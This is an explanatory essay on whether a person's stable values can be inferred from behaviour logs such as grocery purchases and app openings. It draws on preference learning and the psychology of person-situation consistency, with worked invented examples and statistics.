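# Can stable values be recovered from logs of a person's observed behaviour?

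## What would count as recovering a person's values from a log?

A behaviour log is a record of what a person did, made as a by-product of ordinary activity. A supermarket keeps a customer's purchases, a search engine keeps queries and clicks, and a phone can keep a record of when its owner opened each app. Platforms have long analysed these logs to target advertisements and hold people's attention. *Value Faces* (2026) points out that language models can now also interpret people's old messages, searches and purchases for signs of their values, although people left those traces for other purposes.

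Recovering a person's values from a log means inferring what matters to them in general from what they did in particular circumstances, so the inference can fail when the circumstances change, even if it describes the log perfectly.

### One shopper, four explanations

Suppose Maya's online grocery account shows that she bought the cheapest version of everything on her list, every week for a year. She may value thrift, or she may simply have had little money. The shop's website may list the cheapest product first, and she may take whatever comes up. Or she may believe that brands do not differ, in which case paying more would be pointless however rich or generous she was. Each explanation fits the whole year of purchases, and more than one could be true. But they imply different purchases if conditions change, for example if her income rises or the website lists products in a different order.

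| Explanation | After a pay rise | When guests come | In a shop that lists expensive products first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift | Still buys the cheapest and saves the difference | Buys the cheapest, in larger amounts | Searches for the cheapest |
| Low income | Moves to products she likes better | Spends more if she can cut back later | Searches for the cheapest |
| The shop sorts by price | No change in the same shop | No change in the same shop | Buys the expensive ones |
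| Belief that brands do not differ | Cheapest staples, but better fish or fruit, where she can see the difference | Cheapest staples, better fish or fruit | Searches for the cheapest |

### What a log leaves out

Nobody can choose between these explanations from the purchases alone because the deciding facts are missing. Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues (2013) describe the strengths and gaps of logs in *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis*, drawing on their experience at Microsoft and Google. Logs capture what millions of people actually do, including things they forget or would rather not mention, but not their intent, attention or beliefs. Someone who leaves a page of search results without clicking may have found nothing useful, or may have read the answer on the page itself. In another of their examples, office workers answered the phone more often when their status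 showed them as busy. The log did not show why, but a survey found that busy people took a call as a sign that the matter was important, since the caller could have sent an email.

Logs usually omit which options a person noticed, too. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. An observer who assumes that the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, some mistakes about the available options did no harm on average, while the worst led to a belief opposite to the truth. Logs also don't show whether people would have chosen options that the system never offered. Dumais and colleagues note that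 people rarely searched for old posts on Twitter, perhaps because old posts were dull, or perhaps only because the search tool returned recent ones.

A log can also omit the social context of an action. In *Beyond Screen Time*, Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.6 million app events from 1,972 people. They acknowledge that an opening event records only that an app came to the foreground at a certain time. It doesn't distinguish between posting, messaging a friend, scrolling and opening the app by mistake. It also doesn't show who the person was interacting with or why they opened the app.

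### Values, preferences, traits, dispositions and states

A value is a broad goal, such as security or fairness, that matters to a person across many situations. This definition follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who writes in *Understanding values* (2022) that values differ from attitudes and norms because they transcend particular actions and situations. People rank their values, and most actions involve trade-offs between them. Maya might care about thrift and still buy good wine for her guests because hospitality matters more to her that evening. An endorsed value is one that a person stands by on reflection, whether or not their behaviour follows it.

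A preference is much simpler than a value. In the mathematical sense, it is only an ordering of two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three readings of that ordering: a tendency to choose one option over the other, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. Maya's purchases are evidence of what she tends to choose, but they provide little evidence of what she likes more and even less of her considered judgement.

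Psychologists also describe how people act in terms of dispositions, traits and states. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, either in general or in certain circumstances, such as reaching for the cheapest packet when shopping alone. A trait is a broad disposition on which people differ, such as extraversion or conscientiousness, and researchers usually measure it as an average level. A state is how a person is acting or feeling at one moment, described on the same scale as the trait. For example, Maya may be generally careful but act carelessly one day. None of these is itself a value, because a person can have a steady tendency that serves no goal they consider important, or one that they would gladly lose.

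### How a log becomes a claim about a person

Preference learning fits a model of what someone prefers to the choices they made. The commonest version gives each option *c* a utility *U(c)*, a number for how good the option is to the chooser, and assumes that

P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c)).

The person is more likely to choose better options, and β sets how much more likely. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. The researcher then infers the utilities that would have made the observed choices probable. Suppose Maya chooses each week between two packets of pasta priced one pound apart, and that utility falls by *w* for each extra pound. With β = 1 and *w* = 3, she has a probability of about 95% of choosing the cheaper packet. If she buys the cheaper packet all year, the estimate of *w* rises by the same amount whichever of the four explanations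 is true, because the model includes only prices and choices, not her income or the layout of the website.

A good fit is also easy to come by. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence accounts for it completely and is useless for anything else. (There are proofs, too, about how far choices alone can settle what someone wants.)

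Persona modelling produces a profile of a person, often for a language model to act out, and uses it to predict what that person would say or do. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, built such profiles from search, click and shopping records. One language model condenses each day's actions into short statements of intent. Another sorts two to four weeks of these statements into several personas, each with a label, a description and the statements that support it. Training rewards personas whose supporting statements are consistent with each other and whose wording does not go beyond them. Some researchers try to infer motives directly. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) prompts a language model to identify, among other things, a user's "stable core motivation in this kind of dialogue" from 50 exchanges with role-playing chatbot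 characters. The last five words sensibly limit the claim to role-playing chats, but a reader of the finished profile could easily forget that limit.

### Three tests

It seems reasonable to require the claim "Maya values thrift" to pass three tests before we count it as recovered from her log.

A value recovered from a log should last. If Maya's supposed thrift disappears within a month without her changing her mind, it was a mood or a response to that month's bills. The value need not be permanent, since people revise their values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) distinguish a change that someone would endorse after reconsidering what is important from drift under pressure or manipulation, and only the first is a change of values in the full sense.

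A recovered value should predict behaviour in situations absent from the log, because a goal that operated only in Maya's usual shop in an ordinary week would not, by definition, be a value. According to Schwartz, a value influences action when it is relevant to the context and important to the person, so one lavish dinner does not show that Maya doesn't value thrift if something she ranks higher was at stake. A fair test requires specifying beforehand which new situations the value should influence Maya in, and what she would then do.

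Maya should also endorse the description. Edelman and colleagues stress that choices mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. A person who puts career before relationships looks the same from outside whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. People can often tell the difference themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly separated the content that draws engagement from the content they thought an ideal feed should put first. Endorsing a description takes more than agreeing that it is accurate. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), participants rated inferences about their own motivations drawn from records of their interactions, and judged about three-quarters of the inferences to be deep. But someone can find it deep and true that they shop to calm their nerves without considering this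 one of their values. People also endorse flattering descriptions too easily, which is a reason to apply the other two tests as well.

Many studies instead judge success by how well they predict more of the same log. Choi and colleagues, for instance, check whether their personas help to rank the items each user will interact with on the same service in the following week. That is a sensible goal for a recommender system, but it meets none of the three tests. A week is too short to show that a value lasts, and even a longer run of correct predictions would not show it, because a low income or a website's sorting order can also keep behaviour steady for years. The new data come from the same kind of situation as the old, and nobody has asked the user anything.

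Schmitt and colleagues found that Danish teenagers' use of social media peaked just before school began at eight, dipped in blocks the length of a lesson and rose again at recess. That pattern could predict next Tuesday's use quite well, but much of its regularity comes from the school timetable. The researchers could also match an unlabelled trace to the right person in 15 to 22% of cases, depending on the group, compared with less than 0.5% by guessing. But a log can identify a person, as a fingerprint does, without showing what they value.

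Benchmarks that aim at values or motives directly have a related weakness in how they determine the right answers. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior2Value*, collected 5,440 purchases from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, each with the shopper's activity in the same product category over the preceding day. A language model and human annotators assigned the values for most of them, and psychology experts labelled the test cases from scratch. The shoppers were not consulted, so an answer counts as correct if it agrees with an expert's reading of the same record. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that an expensive purchase need not mean indifference to price, and they train their model to recognise when the evidence for a value is insufficient. Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues (2026), in *LogToPersona*, infer goals, worries and spending habits from a single day of phone activity. They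 used a language model to invent 1,600 people and write a log to suit each one. This served their main purpose of running the inference within a phone's memory, but invented people have no later behaviour that could prove a profile wrong.

### Person, situation, interaction and error

The second test, prediction in new situations, needs a little statistics because it involves generalising from a small sample of behaviour. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes the same difficulty in judging soldiers at work, where an examiner sees a soldier do a few tasks on a few occasions and wants to know how the soldier performs across all tasks and occasions.

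The invented figures below show the percentage of groceries for which each of three shoppers chose the cheapest product available, averaged over many weeks of each kind. In this example, Maya's low income is the real reason for her habits.

| | Ordinary weeks | After a pay rise | Guests coming | Shopper's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 100 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Omar | 70 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Lena | 70 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
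| Situation's average | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The person effect is the difference between a shopper's average and the overall average of 60, which for Maya is +10. The situation effect is the same difference for a kind of week, +20 for ordinary weeks. Adding both effects to the overall average gives an expected 90 for Maya in an ordinary week. Her actual figure is 100, and the extra 10 is the person-by-situation interaction, the part of behaviour that neither her average nor the situation's usual effect explains. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, calculates the interaction by subtracting the person's average and the situation's average from the score, then adding back the overall average. For Maya after a pay rise this is 50 − 70 − 60 + 60 = −20. Error is the difference between a single week's figure and her usual figure for weeks of that kind. If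 she buys the cheapest product 46% of the time in one week after the rise, the error is −4. Telling error from interaction requires repeated observations in the same kind of situation.

Squaring each effect and summing over the nine cells shows how much of the variation each part accounts for. Here the situation accounts for 60%, the interaction for 25% and the person for 15% (the between-person share).

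A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from +1 (they rise together in a straight line) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises). The three shoppers' scores in ordinary weeks correlate at +0.87 with their scores in weeks with guests, and at −0.87 with their scores in weeks after a pay rise. Three people are far too few for a real study, but researchers call this quantity cross-situational consistency, meaning agreement between people's relative standing in one kind of situation and in another. Temporal stability is agreement between their relative standing at different times in the same kind of situation. A log can show high temporal stability while containing no evidence about cross-situational consistency.

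Reliability is the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. The shoppers' true figures for ordinary weeks have a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 200. If the error variance in a single week, averaged across shoppers, is also 200, one week's score has a reliability of 200 / (200 + 200) = 0.5. Averaging 52 weeks divides the error variance by 52 and raises reliability to 0.98. The year-long log therefore measures almost perfectly how these people shop in ordinary weeks, but anyone who relies on it will still expect Maya to be the thriftiest of the three after a pay rise, when she is actually the least thrifty. Logging more ordinary weeks would not correct this prediction. Maya scores 20 points above the average shopper in those weeks, but they can't be used to work out that half of the gap is her general tendency and half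 is specific to ordinary weeks.

In the long person-situation debate, psychologists argued over how large these parts are in real life. Lakey reports estimates from 22 samples of people who rated their anxiety in situations such as giving a speech or receiving a police summons. The interaction accounted for 17% of the variance, the person for 8% and the situation for 7%, with the rest going to error and other sources. These estimates come from questionnaire answers rather than observed behaviour, and the proportions vary with the subject and design of the study. In two studies of therapy groups whose members rated how anxious each of the others made them, the interaction accounted for 37% and the person for 15%. The "situation" in those studies was another group member, and information about other people is among the things a purchase record or a list of app openings is least likely to contain.

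## How consistent is behaviour from one situation to another?

Psychologists began measuring cross-situational consistency in the 1920s, expecting to find a lot of it. If honesty is a trait, they reasoned, people should rank in roughly the same order of honesty in every situation, so a child who cheats less than her classmates on an arithmetic test should also cheat less at games and leave other people's money alone. Anyone who infers a value from a behaviour log relies on a similar assumption, because the log usually covers only a few kinds of situation.

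### The early studies

In a study published in 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. In some tests, the children marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly recorded the original answers. In others, they reported their own scores in athletic contests or were left with coins within reach. Honesty in one situation correlated at only about 0.20 with honesty in another. If scores follow a bell curve, the more honest of two children in one test has a 56% chance of being the more honest in the next, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

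A year later, Theodore Newcomb found an even lower average correlation between situations, about 0.14. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes how Newcomb studied extraversion in 51 boys across 21 situations at a summer camp. He collected daily records of behaviour, such as how much of the time a boy talked at the table and how much he worked or played alone. The result shocked Newcomb, who eventually gave up studying personality and became a social psychologist.

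Walter Mischel reviewed four decades of such research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). Single behaviours in different situations typically correlated at about 0.1 to 0.3, and scores on personality questionnaires rarely predicted behaviour much better. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance. Many psychologists read the book as an attempt to abolish their field, and they spent the 1970s and early 1980s arguing over whether the person or the situation explained more. Mischel thought both sides had misunderstood the issue. He had never doubted that people have a lasting character of some kind, but he did doubt that it would put them in the same rank order in every situation.

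Low correlations, though, could arise either because people's rankings relative to one another really change between situations or because a single observation is a poor measure of a person.

### Averages over many occasions

Seymour Epstein defended the second explanation in 1979. He argued that psychologists were judging character from too few observations, like judging a pupil's mathematics from one exam question. Diener and Larsen (1984) recount in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* that Epstein showed, for many kinds of response, that reliability increases as the researcher averages over more occasions.

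The reason is arithmetical. Suppose each observation is the sum of a steady part, which differs between people, and a fluctuation, which differs from one occasion to the next for no lasting reason. The correlation *r* between two single occasions is then the steady part's share of the variance. Averaging over *k* occasions leaves the steady part as it was and divides the variance of the fluctuations by *k*. Two such averages therefore correlate at

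r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With *r* = 0.15 and *k* = 30, it gives a correlation of 0.84 between the two averages. The person with the higher first average has an 82% chance of also having the higher second average, up from 55% for single occasions. A year of weekly shopping trips would raise the correlation to 0.90.

Epstein was right about this, so one popular reading of Newcomb's result is wrong. A correlation of 0.15 between single acts doesn't show that people lack lasting differences, because large, lasting differences in their average behaviour can produce that figure. But the formula rests on the assumptions that any behaviour that doesn't repeat is fluctuation and that any behaviour that does repeat is characteristic of the person in general.

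### Repeating one situation

Mischel and Philip Peake challenged that assumption in 1982. Over a semester, they repeatedly observed how conscientious and friendly students at a college in the American Midwest were in the same situations, in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students themselves had proposed the behaviours to watch, which answers the complaint that researchers had picked behaviours that meant nothing to the people being studied. The students behaved fairly consistently within one kind of situation, but someone who was more conscientious than most in one kind could be distinctly less conscientious in another.

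Averaging a person's behaviour over repeats of one situation shows how stable it is over time, but not how consistent it is across situations. For example, a record of a student arriving promptly for lectures doesn't show whether she returns her library books on time, however many lectures it covers.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that on any single occasion, 15% of the variation among people comes from lasting general differences, 25% from each person's own way of reacting to that kind of situation (the person-by-situation interaction), and 60% from momentary fluctuation. The table gives the resulting correlations between two averages.

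| Occasions in each average | Both averages from the same kind of situation | Averages from two different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Averaging removes the 60% but not the 25%, because a person's particular way of reacting to a situation recurs each time they are in it. The values in the last column therefore cannot exceed 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.25), or 0.38. A researcher who put the single-occasion correlation of 0.15 into the Spearman-Brown formula would expect a correlation of 0.84 after 30 occasions but would get 0.36.

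This objection applies to behaviour logs. A grocery website records the same kind of occasion hundreds of times, so adding another year of Maya's purchases only takes an analyst to a lower row in the table's middle column. Estimating the right-hand column would require observations from other kinds of occasion, which the shop doesn't have. Testing a profile on more of the same log also measures only the middle column, so the results will keep looking better as the log grows.

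A phone can record its owner in more situations than a shop can, because the owner carries it to work, to bed and on holiday. But an average over all the phone's logs still depends on the owner's current mix of situations. If that mix changed, say because the owner retired or had a child, the average could change even if the owner's habits in each kind of situation stayed the same.

Mischel and Peake also found that the students' sense of their own consistency was closely related to how stable their behaviour was over time, but unrelated to how much it varied from one kind of situation to another. So asking people whether a profile fits them may not expose this error. Maya, who has bought the cheapest pasta every week for a year, might well agree that she is a thrifty person because she, like the analyst, is inferring a general trait from one repeated purchase.

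### Feelings at 3,512 moments

Diener and Larsen compared the two kinds of agreement in daily life. They gave 42 students at the University of Illinois watches whose alarms went off at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm, the students rated how they felt at that moment and noted what they were doing, which produced 3,512 reports. Diener and Larsen then compared work with recreation, company with solitude, and novel situations with typical ones.

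The first two columns below compare students' averages in the first three weeks with those in the last three, within one kind of situation. The third compares their averages at work with those at leisure. The last is an estimate of how one random moment at work compares with one at leisure. All the figures include a correction for measurement error.

| Self-rating | Over time, at work | Over time, at leisure | Work and leisure, averages | Work and leisure, single moments |
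|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Sociable | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Physically active | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Negative feelings | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Satisfied with life | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Productivity behaves much as Mischel and Peake would predict. Students who felt more productive at work than their peers still did when asked later, and the same was true of leisure, but students' rankings at work had little to do with their rankings at leisure. An analyst with only the work reports would have had a stable, well-measured score that was nearly useless for predicting how productive students felt in their leisure time. Negative feelings fit Epstein's view better. How bad a student felt at one moment hardly predicted how bad they felt at another, but the students who were unhappier on average at work were mostly also unhappier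 on average at leisure.

The consistency of a given response also depends on which situations are compared. Physical activity correlated at 0.54 between work and leisure but at only 0.15 between company and solitude, and the second figure could not have been inferred from the first.

Satisfaction with life, which is a judgement, stayed almost unchanged from one kind of situation to another. Ratings of how productive or active someone is were far less consistent, which is awkward for value inference because they are much closer to what a log could capture. Not all judgements were consistent, however, since self-esteem in company correlated at only 0.54 with self-esteem when alone.

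The same data give some support for using logs. Across 32 self-ratings, those that were steadier over time also tended to be more consistent across situations, with a correlation of 0.81. Steadiness is therefore some evidence of consistency, although productivity was also steady over time. But this steadiness was across whole days of mixed activity, which a single shop's log can't show.

Diener and Larsen also found that some students changed less than others, whichever two kinds of situation they compared. A profile drawn from one kind of situation might describe those people quite well in other kinds, but we can't identify them from a log that covers only one kind.

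These results all come from self-ratings by 42 students. The uncorrected correlation between productivity at work and productivity in leisure was 0.16, but with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.44. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than any single correlation in the table.

### Wide variation around a steady average

William Fleeson brought the two findings together in 2001. In three studies, people rated several times a day how extraverted, how conscientious and so on they had just been acting. Within a couple of weeks, the typical person showed nearly every level of every trait. Introverts and extraverts alike would be talkative at dinner and silent in the library. Yet each person's average hardly changed from one part of the study to another.

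In 2009, Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher pooled 15 studies of this kind, with more than 20,000 reports. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.42 to 0.56 with people's average behaviour, well above the limit that many readers had inferred from Mischel's book. But as *How Stable, Really?* recounts, behaviour varied more within people than between them, and "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states".

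The two camps were describing much the same data. The share of variation in a state that lies between people is also the expected correlation between two random moments. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite earlier estimates of 0.18 to 0.33 for this share, close to the range that Mischel found discouraging. For averages of 30 moments each, the Spearman-Brown formula converts those figures to correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, the near-perfect stability that Fleeson found.

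Fleeson concluded that a trait is best described as a whole distribution of states, with a typical level and a typical spread. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) added that social-cognitive mechanisms, such as the person's goals and ways of interpreting events, produce these states. On this theory, even a perfect record of someone's average behaviour only describes how the person acts. It leaves out the mechanisms that explain the behaviour, and values would presumably belong among those mechanisms, with goals.

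### Does the average come from the person or from the surroundings?

People's average behaviour in daily life may stay steady because their situations do. A receptionist who talks to strangers all day and a night guard who talks to nobody could differ in average talkativeness for years, even if they would behave identically in the same job. People also choose many of their surroundings, which makes the effects of situation and personality harder to separate. Fleeson's earlier studies couldn't rule out stable situations as the explanation, because they followed participants in their ordinary lives.

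Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, controlled the surroundings by bringing 97 people into the laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions each. They also had 183 observers rate how these people acted, in case people only felt changeable while looking much the same to everyone else.

Averages and other features of each person's distribution were highly consistent, with correlations of about 0.80. The participants' situations no longer came from their own jobs, friends and routines, so Fleeson and Law concluded that the people themselves were responsible for the consistency. The observers also confirmed that most of the variation was within each person. The consistency is good evidence that a person's averages in a behaviour log reflect more than the situations they happen to meet.

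An average from one situation may still not hold in another. Averages over the same mixture of sessions would agree closely even if people each reacted to every kind of session in their own way, because both averages would include the same reactions. If every year brought Maya, Omar and Lena the same mixture of ordinary weeks, better-paid weeks and weeks with guests, each person's average would be the same every year, even though Maya comes first in ordinary weeks and last in better-paid ones.

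A laboratory also equalises only the immediate surroundings. Participants still have debts, bad backs and sick parents. If researchers sent all three shoppers to the same experimental supermarket with their own money, Maya would still have a low income, and she would look like the thriftiest person there at every visit. In a result like Fleeson and Law's, "the person" therefore includes everything participants bring with them, and only some of that is character, let alone values.

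The observers rated how people acted during supervised hours, when little was at stake for the rest of their lives. A log of purchases or messages records different behaviour, which is often private and has real consequences, so the figure of 0.80 may not apply to it.

### What both sides now accept

Mischel came to describe the differences between people's averages as real and useful to know. On the whole, some people are more sociable or more punctual than others. *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality*, which argues for the importance of situations, also accepts stable differences in overall level. Fleeson, who argued for traits, made large variation within each person part of his definition of a trait. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* (2020) states that consistency across situations is low or moderate at best, while individual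 differences last over time and trait measures predict many life outcomes.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how to treat the variation in behaviour. Epstein's approach averages it out. Mischel thought that much of it was orderly, because people have no reason to act alike in situations that mean different things to them. He also thought that each person has a stable pattern of reacting to particular kinds of situation, called an if-then signature.

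The agreement concerns personality traits and doesn't automatically extend to all behaviour. *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous* (2024) reports that Fleeson has declared the debate over within personality research, but that it is not fully settled for facial behaviour. The consistency of clicks and purchases also needs to be tested separately.

Bauditz and colleagues recently examined what "the same situation" means, separating the circumstances people encounter from how they interpret them. For example, two commuters can sit in the same traffic jam, one fuming and the other happily listening to music. The researchers had 189 people take part in six weekly online group discussions, which began with friendly topics and moved on to controversial ones. They kept the sessions as similar as they could. They also followed 1,596 people through daily life, asking them where they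 were, who they were with and what they were doing.

In both studies, people's interpretations of their situation correlated with how they said they were acting, though the correlations were only small to medium. They appeared even when everyone faced much the same discussion, which suggests that interpretation matters apart from the situation itself. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same person rated both at the same moment, and a bad mood could affect both answers. In daily life, the correlations also varied with company, place and activity, and some reversed direction. A phone can often record that its owner was at home at nine in the evening, but it is much harder to record whether the owner felt peaceful or lonely, and they may act quite differently depending on which they felt.

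## Do people have stable ways of reacting to particular situations?

If people have if-then signatures, some behaviour that looks inconsistent when researchers rank people against each other is predictable for each person separately. A log could then help predict how a person would act in changed circumstances, if it showed how they react to different kinds of situation and not only how they act on average.

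### Two boys with the same average

The invented figures below show how often two boys at a summer camp, Ben and Sam, insulted or shouted at someone in three situations.

| | After a warning from an adult | After teasing by another child | After praise from an adult | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 50% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Sam | 5% | 75% | 10% | 30% |
| All children | 20% | 40% | 10% | 23% |

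If the three situations are equally common, both boys are aggressive 30% of the time, so a profile built from averages would describe them identically. But a counsellor who has to tell one of them off can expect aggression from Ben and hardly any from Sam. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites research that found a similar failure in language models, which don't track changes of context when given a persona.

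Averaging also removes hints about motives. Perhaps Ben resents taking orders, while Sam worries about his standing among the other children. Mischel describes one person who is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to those with power over him, and another who does the reverse. Their identical averages would reveal little about what either of them cares about.

### The summer-camp study

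Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright looked for such patterns at a summer camp and published the main results in 1994. The camp was a residential treatment programme for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks, according to *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995).

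Earlier researchers had usually defined a situation by its place or activity, such as the dining hall or an arithmetic test. But knowing that a boy loses his temper in woodwork does little to predict how he will behave elsewhere. Shoda and his colleagues wanted features that recur in many places, so they asked children and staff to describe particular campers as fully as they could. The researchers noted the conditions in these descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child.

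The researchers chose five situations from these. In two, another child either teased, provoked or threatened the camper, or made a friendly approach. In the other three, an adult praised the camper, gave a warning, or imposed a "time out", which kept the camper out of the group's activity for a while.

They then converted each child's frequency of a behaviour in each situation into a standard score, which is that frequency minus the average for all the children in that situation, divided by the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average). If the standard deviations in the invented example are 15, 20 and 10 percentage points, Ben scores +2.0 after warnings, −0.5 after teasing and 0 after praise, while Sam scores −1.0, +1.75 and 0. Ben's score after teasing is negative, even though he lashes out nearly a third of the time when other children tease him, because the average for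 the camp is higher.

Standardising removes the usual effect of each situation. The researchers then took two separate samples of each child's encounters, made a profile from each and correlated the two. This correlation depends only on the profiles' shapes, so being more aggressive than the other children by the same amount in every situation would not raise a child's correlation. If the remaining ups and downs were only noise, the correlations would average about zero.

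| Behaviour | Average correlation, all five situations | Average correlation, three unpleasant situations only |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | Not calculated | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

All the averages for the five situations were reliably above zero. The researchers left physical aggression out of these averages because only one child all summer became physically aggressive after praise. For aggression and compliance, the right-hand column is perhaps more impressive. It shows that children differed in stable ways in how they responded to teasing, a warning and a time out relative to one another, as well as in how they took pleasant and unpleasant treatment. For whining and friendly talk, the figures in that column are too small to distinguish from zero.

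Individual children varied a great deal. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others after an adult's warning but less so than average when another child approached kindly, and this child's two profiles correlated at 0.89. Child 28 reacted worst to friendly approaches from other children and not especially badly to warnings, and this child's profiles correlated at 0.49. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure drawn from the study, shows two campers who, like Ben and Sam, were similar in overall verbal aggression but very different in what provoked it.

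Each profile used only part of the summer's data. If each used half, the Spearman-Brown formula suggests that profiles based on a whole summer would correlate at about 0.64 for verbal aggression and 0.32 for friendly or helpful talk. The evidence for signatures is therefore decent for verbal aggression and rather weak for friendly or helpful talk. We also can't learn much about any single child from a correlation across only three or five points, because it is too unstable. And these children were in treatment for the kind of behaviour that was most stable, so other people's signatures could be weaker.

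The children's rank order in aggression still changed a lot from one kind of situation to another, as Newcomb had found at his camp in the 1920s. Both results can be true, because a child with a stable signature moves up and down the ranking in the same way each time the same situations recur.

Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed the observations of 63 college students that Mischel and Peake had collected. Profiles correlated at nearly 0.5 over time for students who thought of themselves as consistently conscientious, but the correlation was trivial for those who thought of themselves as variable. So people who feel consistent may be noticing a real, stable pattern in their behaviour, even if they describe it as a general trait. Some people may also have no clear signature for a given kind of behaviour, in which case we would not find one even in a longer log.

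### From a situation to an act

In 1995, Mischel and Shoda proposed a theory of how an unchanging personality could produce such changeable behaviour. Suppose an adult warns Ben to stop running indoors.

1. Ben notices some features of the situation, perhaps the adult's raised voice and the other children watching.
2. He interprets them in his own way, for example as a humiliation. Another child might hear only a safety rule.
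3. This interpretation activates beliefs (adults always pick on him), feelings (anger) and goals (not losing face). It may suppress others, such as a wish to please.
4. These in turn activate the plans and habits that Ben has available, and he shouts.
5. The adult sends him out of the room, so Ben's own act has put him in a new situation.

A person's reaction to a situation can also affect how they interpret it. In Mischel and Shoda's example, someone waiting for medical results sees the situation as a threat and becomes anxious. The anxiety makes the person look for more signs of danger, which strengthens the sense of threat.

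People differ in how easily each belief, feeling or goal comes to mind, and in how these are connected. Mischel and Shoda assumed that the network of connections stays much the same across situations, but that different situations activate different parts of it. They imagined a woman who gets irritated when she feels ignored and a man who gets irritated when people tell him personal stories. In a quiet office only she would be irritable, and in a chatty one only he would be, although neither of them has changed.

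This theory groups values with goals, as outcomes that a person finds desirable or wants to avoid. They influence which situations people seek out, what those situations mean to them and how they respond. But behaviour also depends on the rest of the network. Ben might shout after warnings because he values his independence, because he expects punishment whatever he does, or because he knows no other way to respond. Each could produce the same signature. A signature therefore rules out some explanations that an average leaves open, such as Ben being equally hostile to everyone, but it doesn't identify the value behind the behaviour.

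Mischel and Shoda also built a computer simulation of 100 imaginary people in 15 situations. The people differed only in how their networks were connected internally and how features of the situations fed into them. Nothing in the simulation represented a general tendency to behave in a certain way. Most of the simulated people still had stable profiles, with an average correlation of 0.66, and some scored higher on average than others. The 0.66 itself means little, because the programmers could raise or lower it by changing the amount of randomness. The differences in average level matter more for reading logs, because they show that a steady average can arise without a general disposition behind it. The simulation does not show whether real people work this way.

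### Reactions in daily life

Kuper, Breil and colleagues (2022), in *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states*, tested the idea in five studies of adults going about their lives, in which 952 people made 32,052 reports. The researchers examined how people's momentary states on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) varied with eight characteristics of their situations, such as how far they involved duty, adversity or other people.

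Researchers usually measure a reaction in such data as a slope. For one person, they fit

state = a + b · (situation − the person's usual situation) + error,

where *a* is the person's usual level and *b* is how much the state changes for each extra point on the situation's scale. If Omar becomes half a point less friendly with each extra point of conflict, his *b* is −0.5. Someone whom conflict doesn't affect has a *b* of zero.

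People's slopes differed substantially. The estimates had an average reliability of 0.47 and an average short-term stability of 0.43. The stability figure is a "latent" correlation, already corrected for measurement error, so even perfectly measured reactions would agree only moderately from one period to another.

Slopes had weak and inconsistent links to average behaviour, questionnaire traits, happiness and demographic characteristics, so an analyst can't infer someone's reactions from an ordinary personality profile. The slopes correlated with each other in four groups, one of which concerned neurotic states. A researcher might therefore be able to combine the related reactions in a group and measure the group more accurately than any single reaction.

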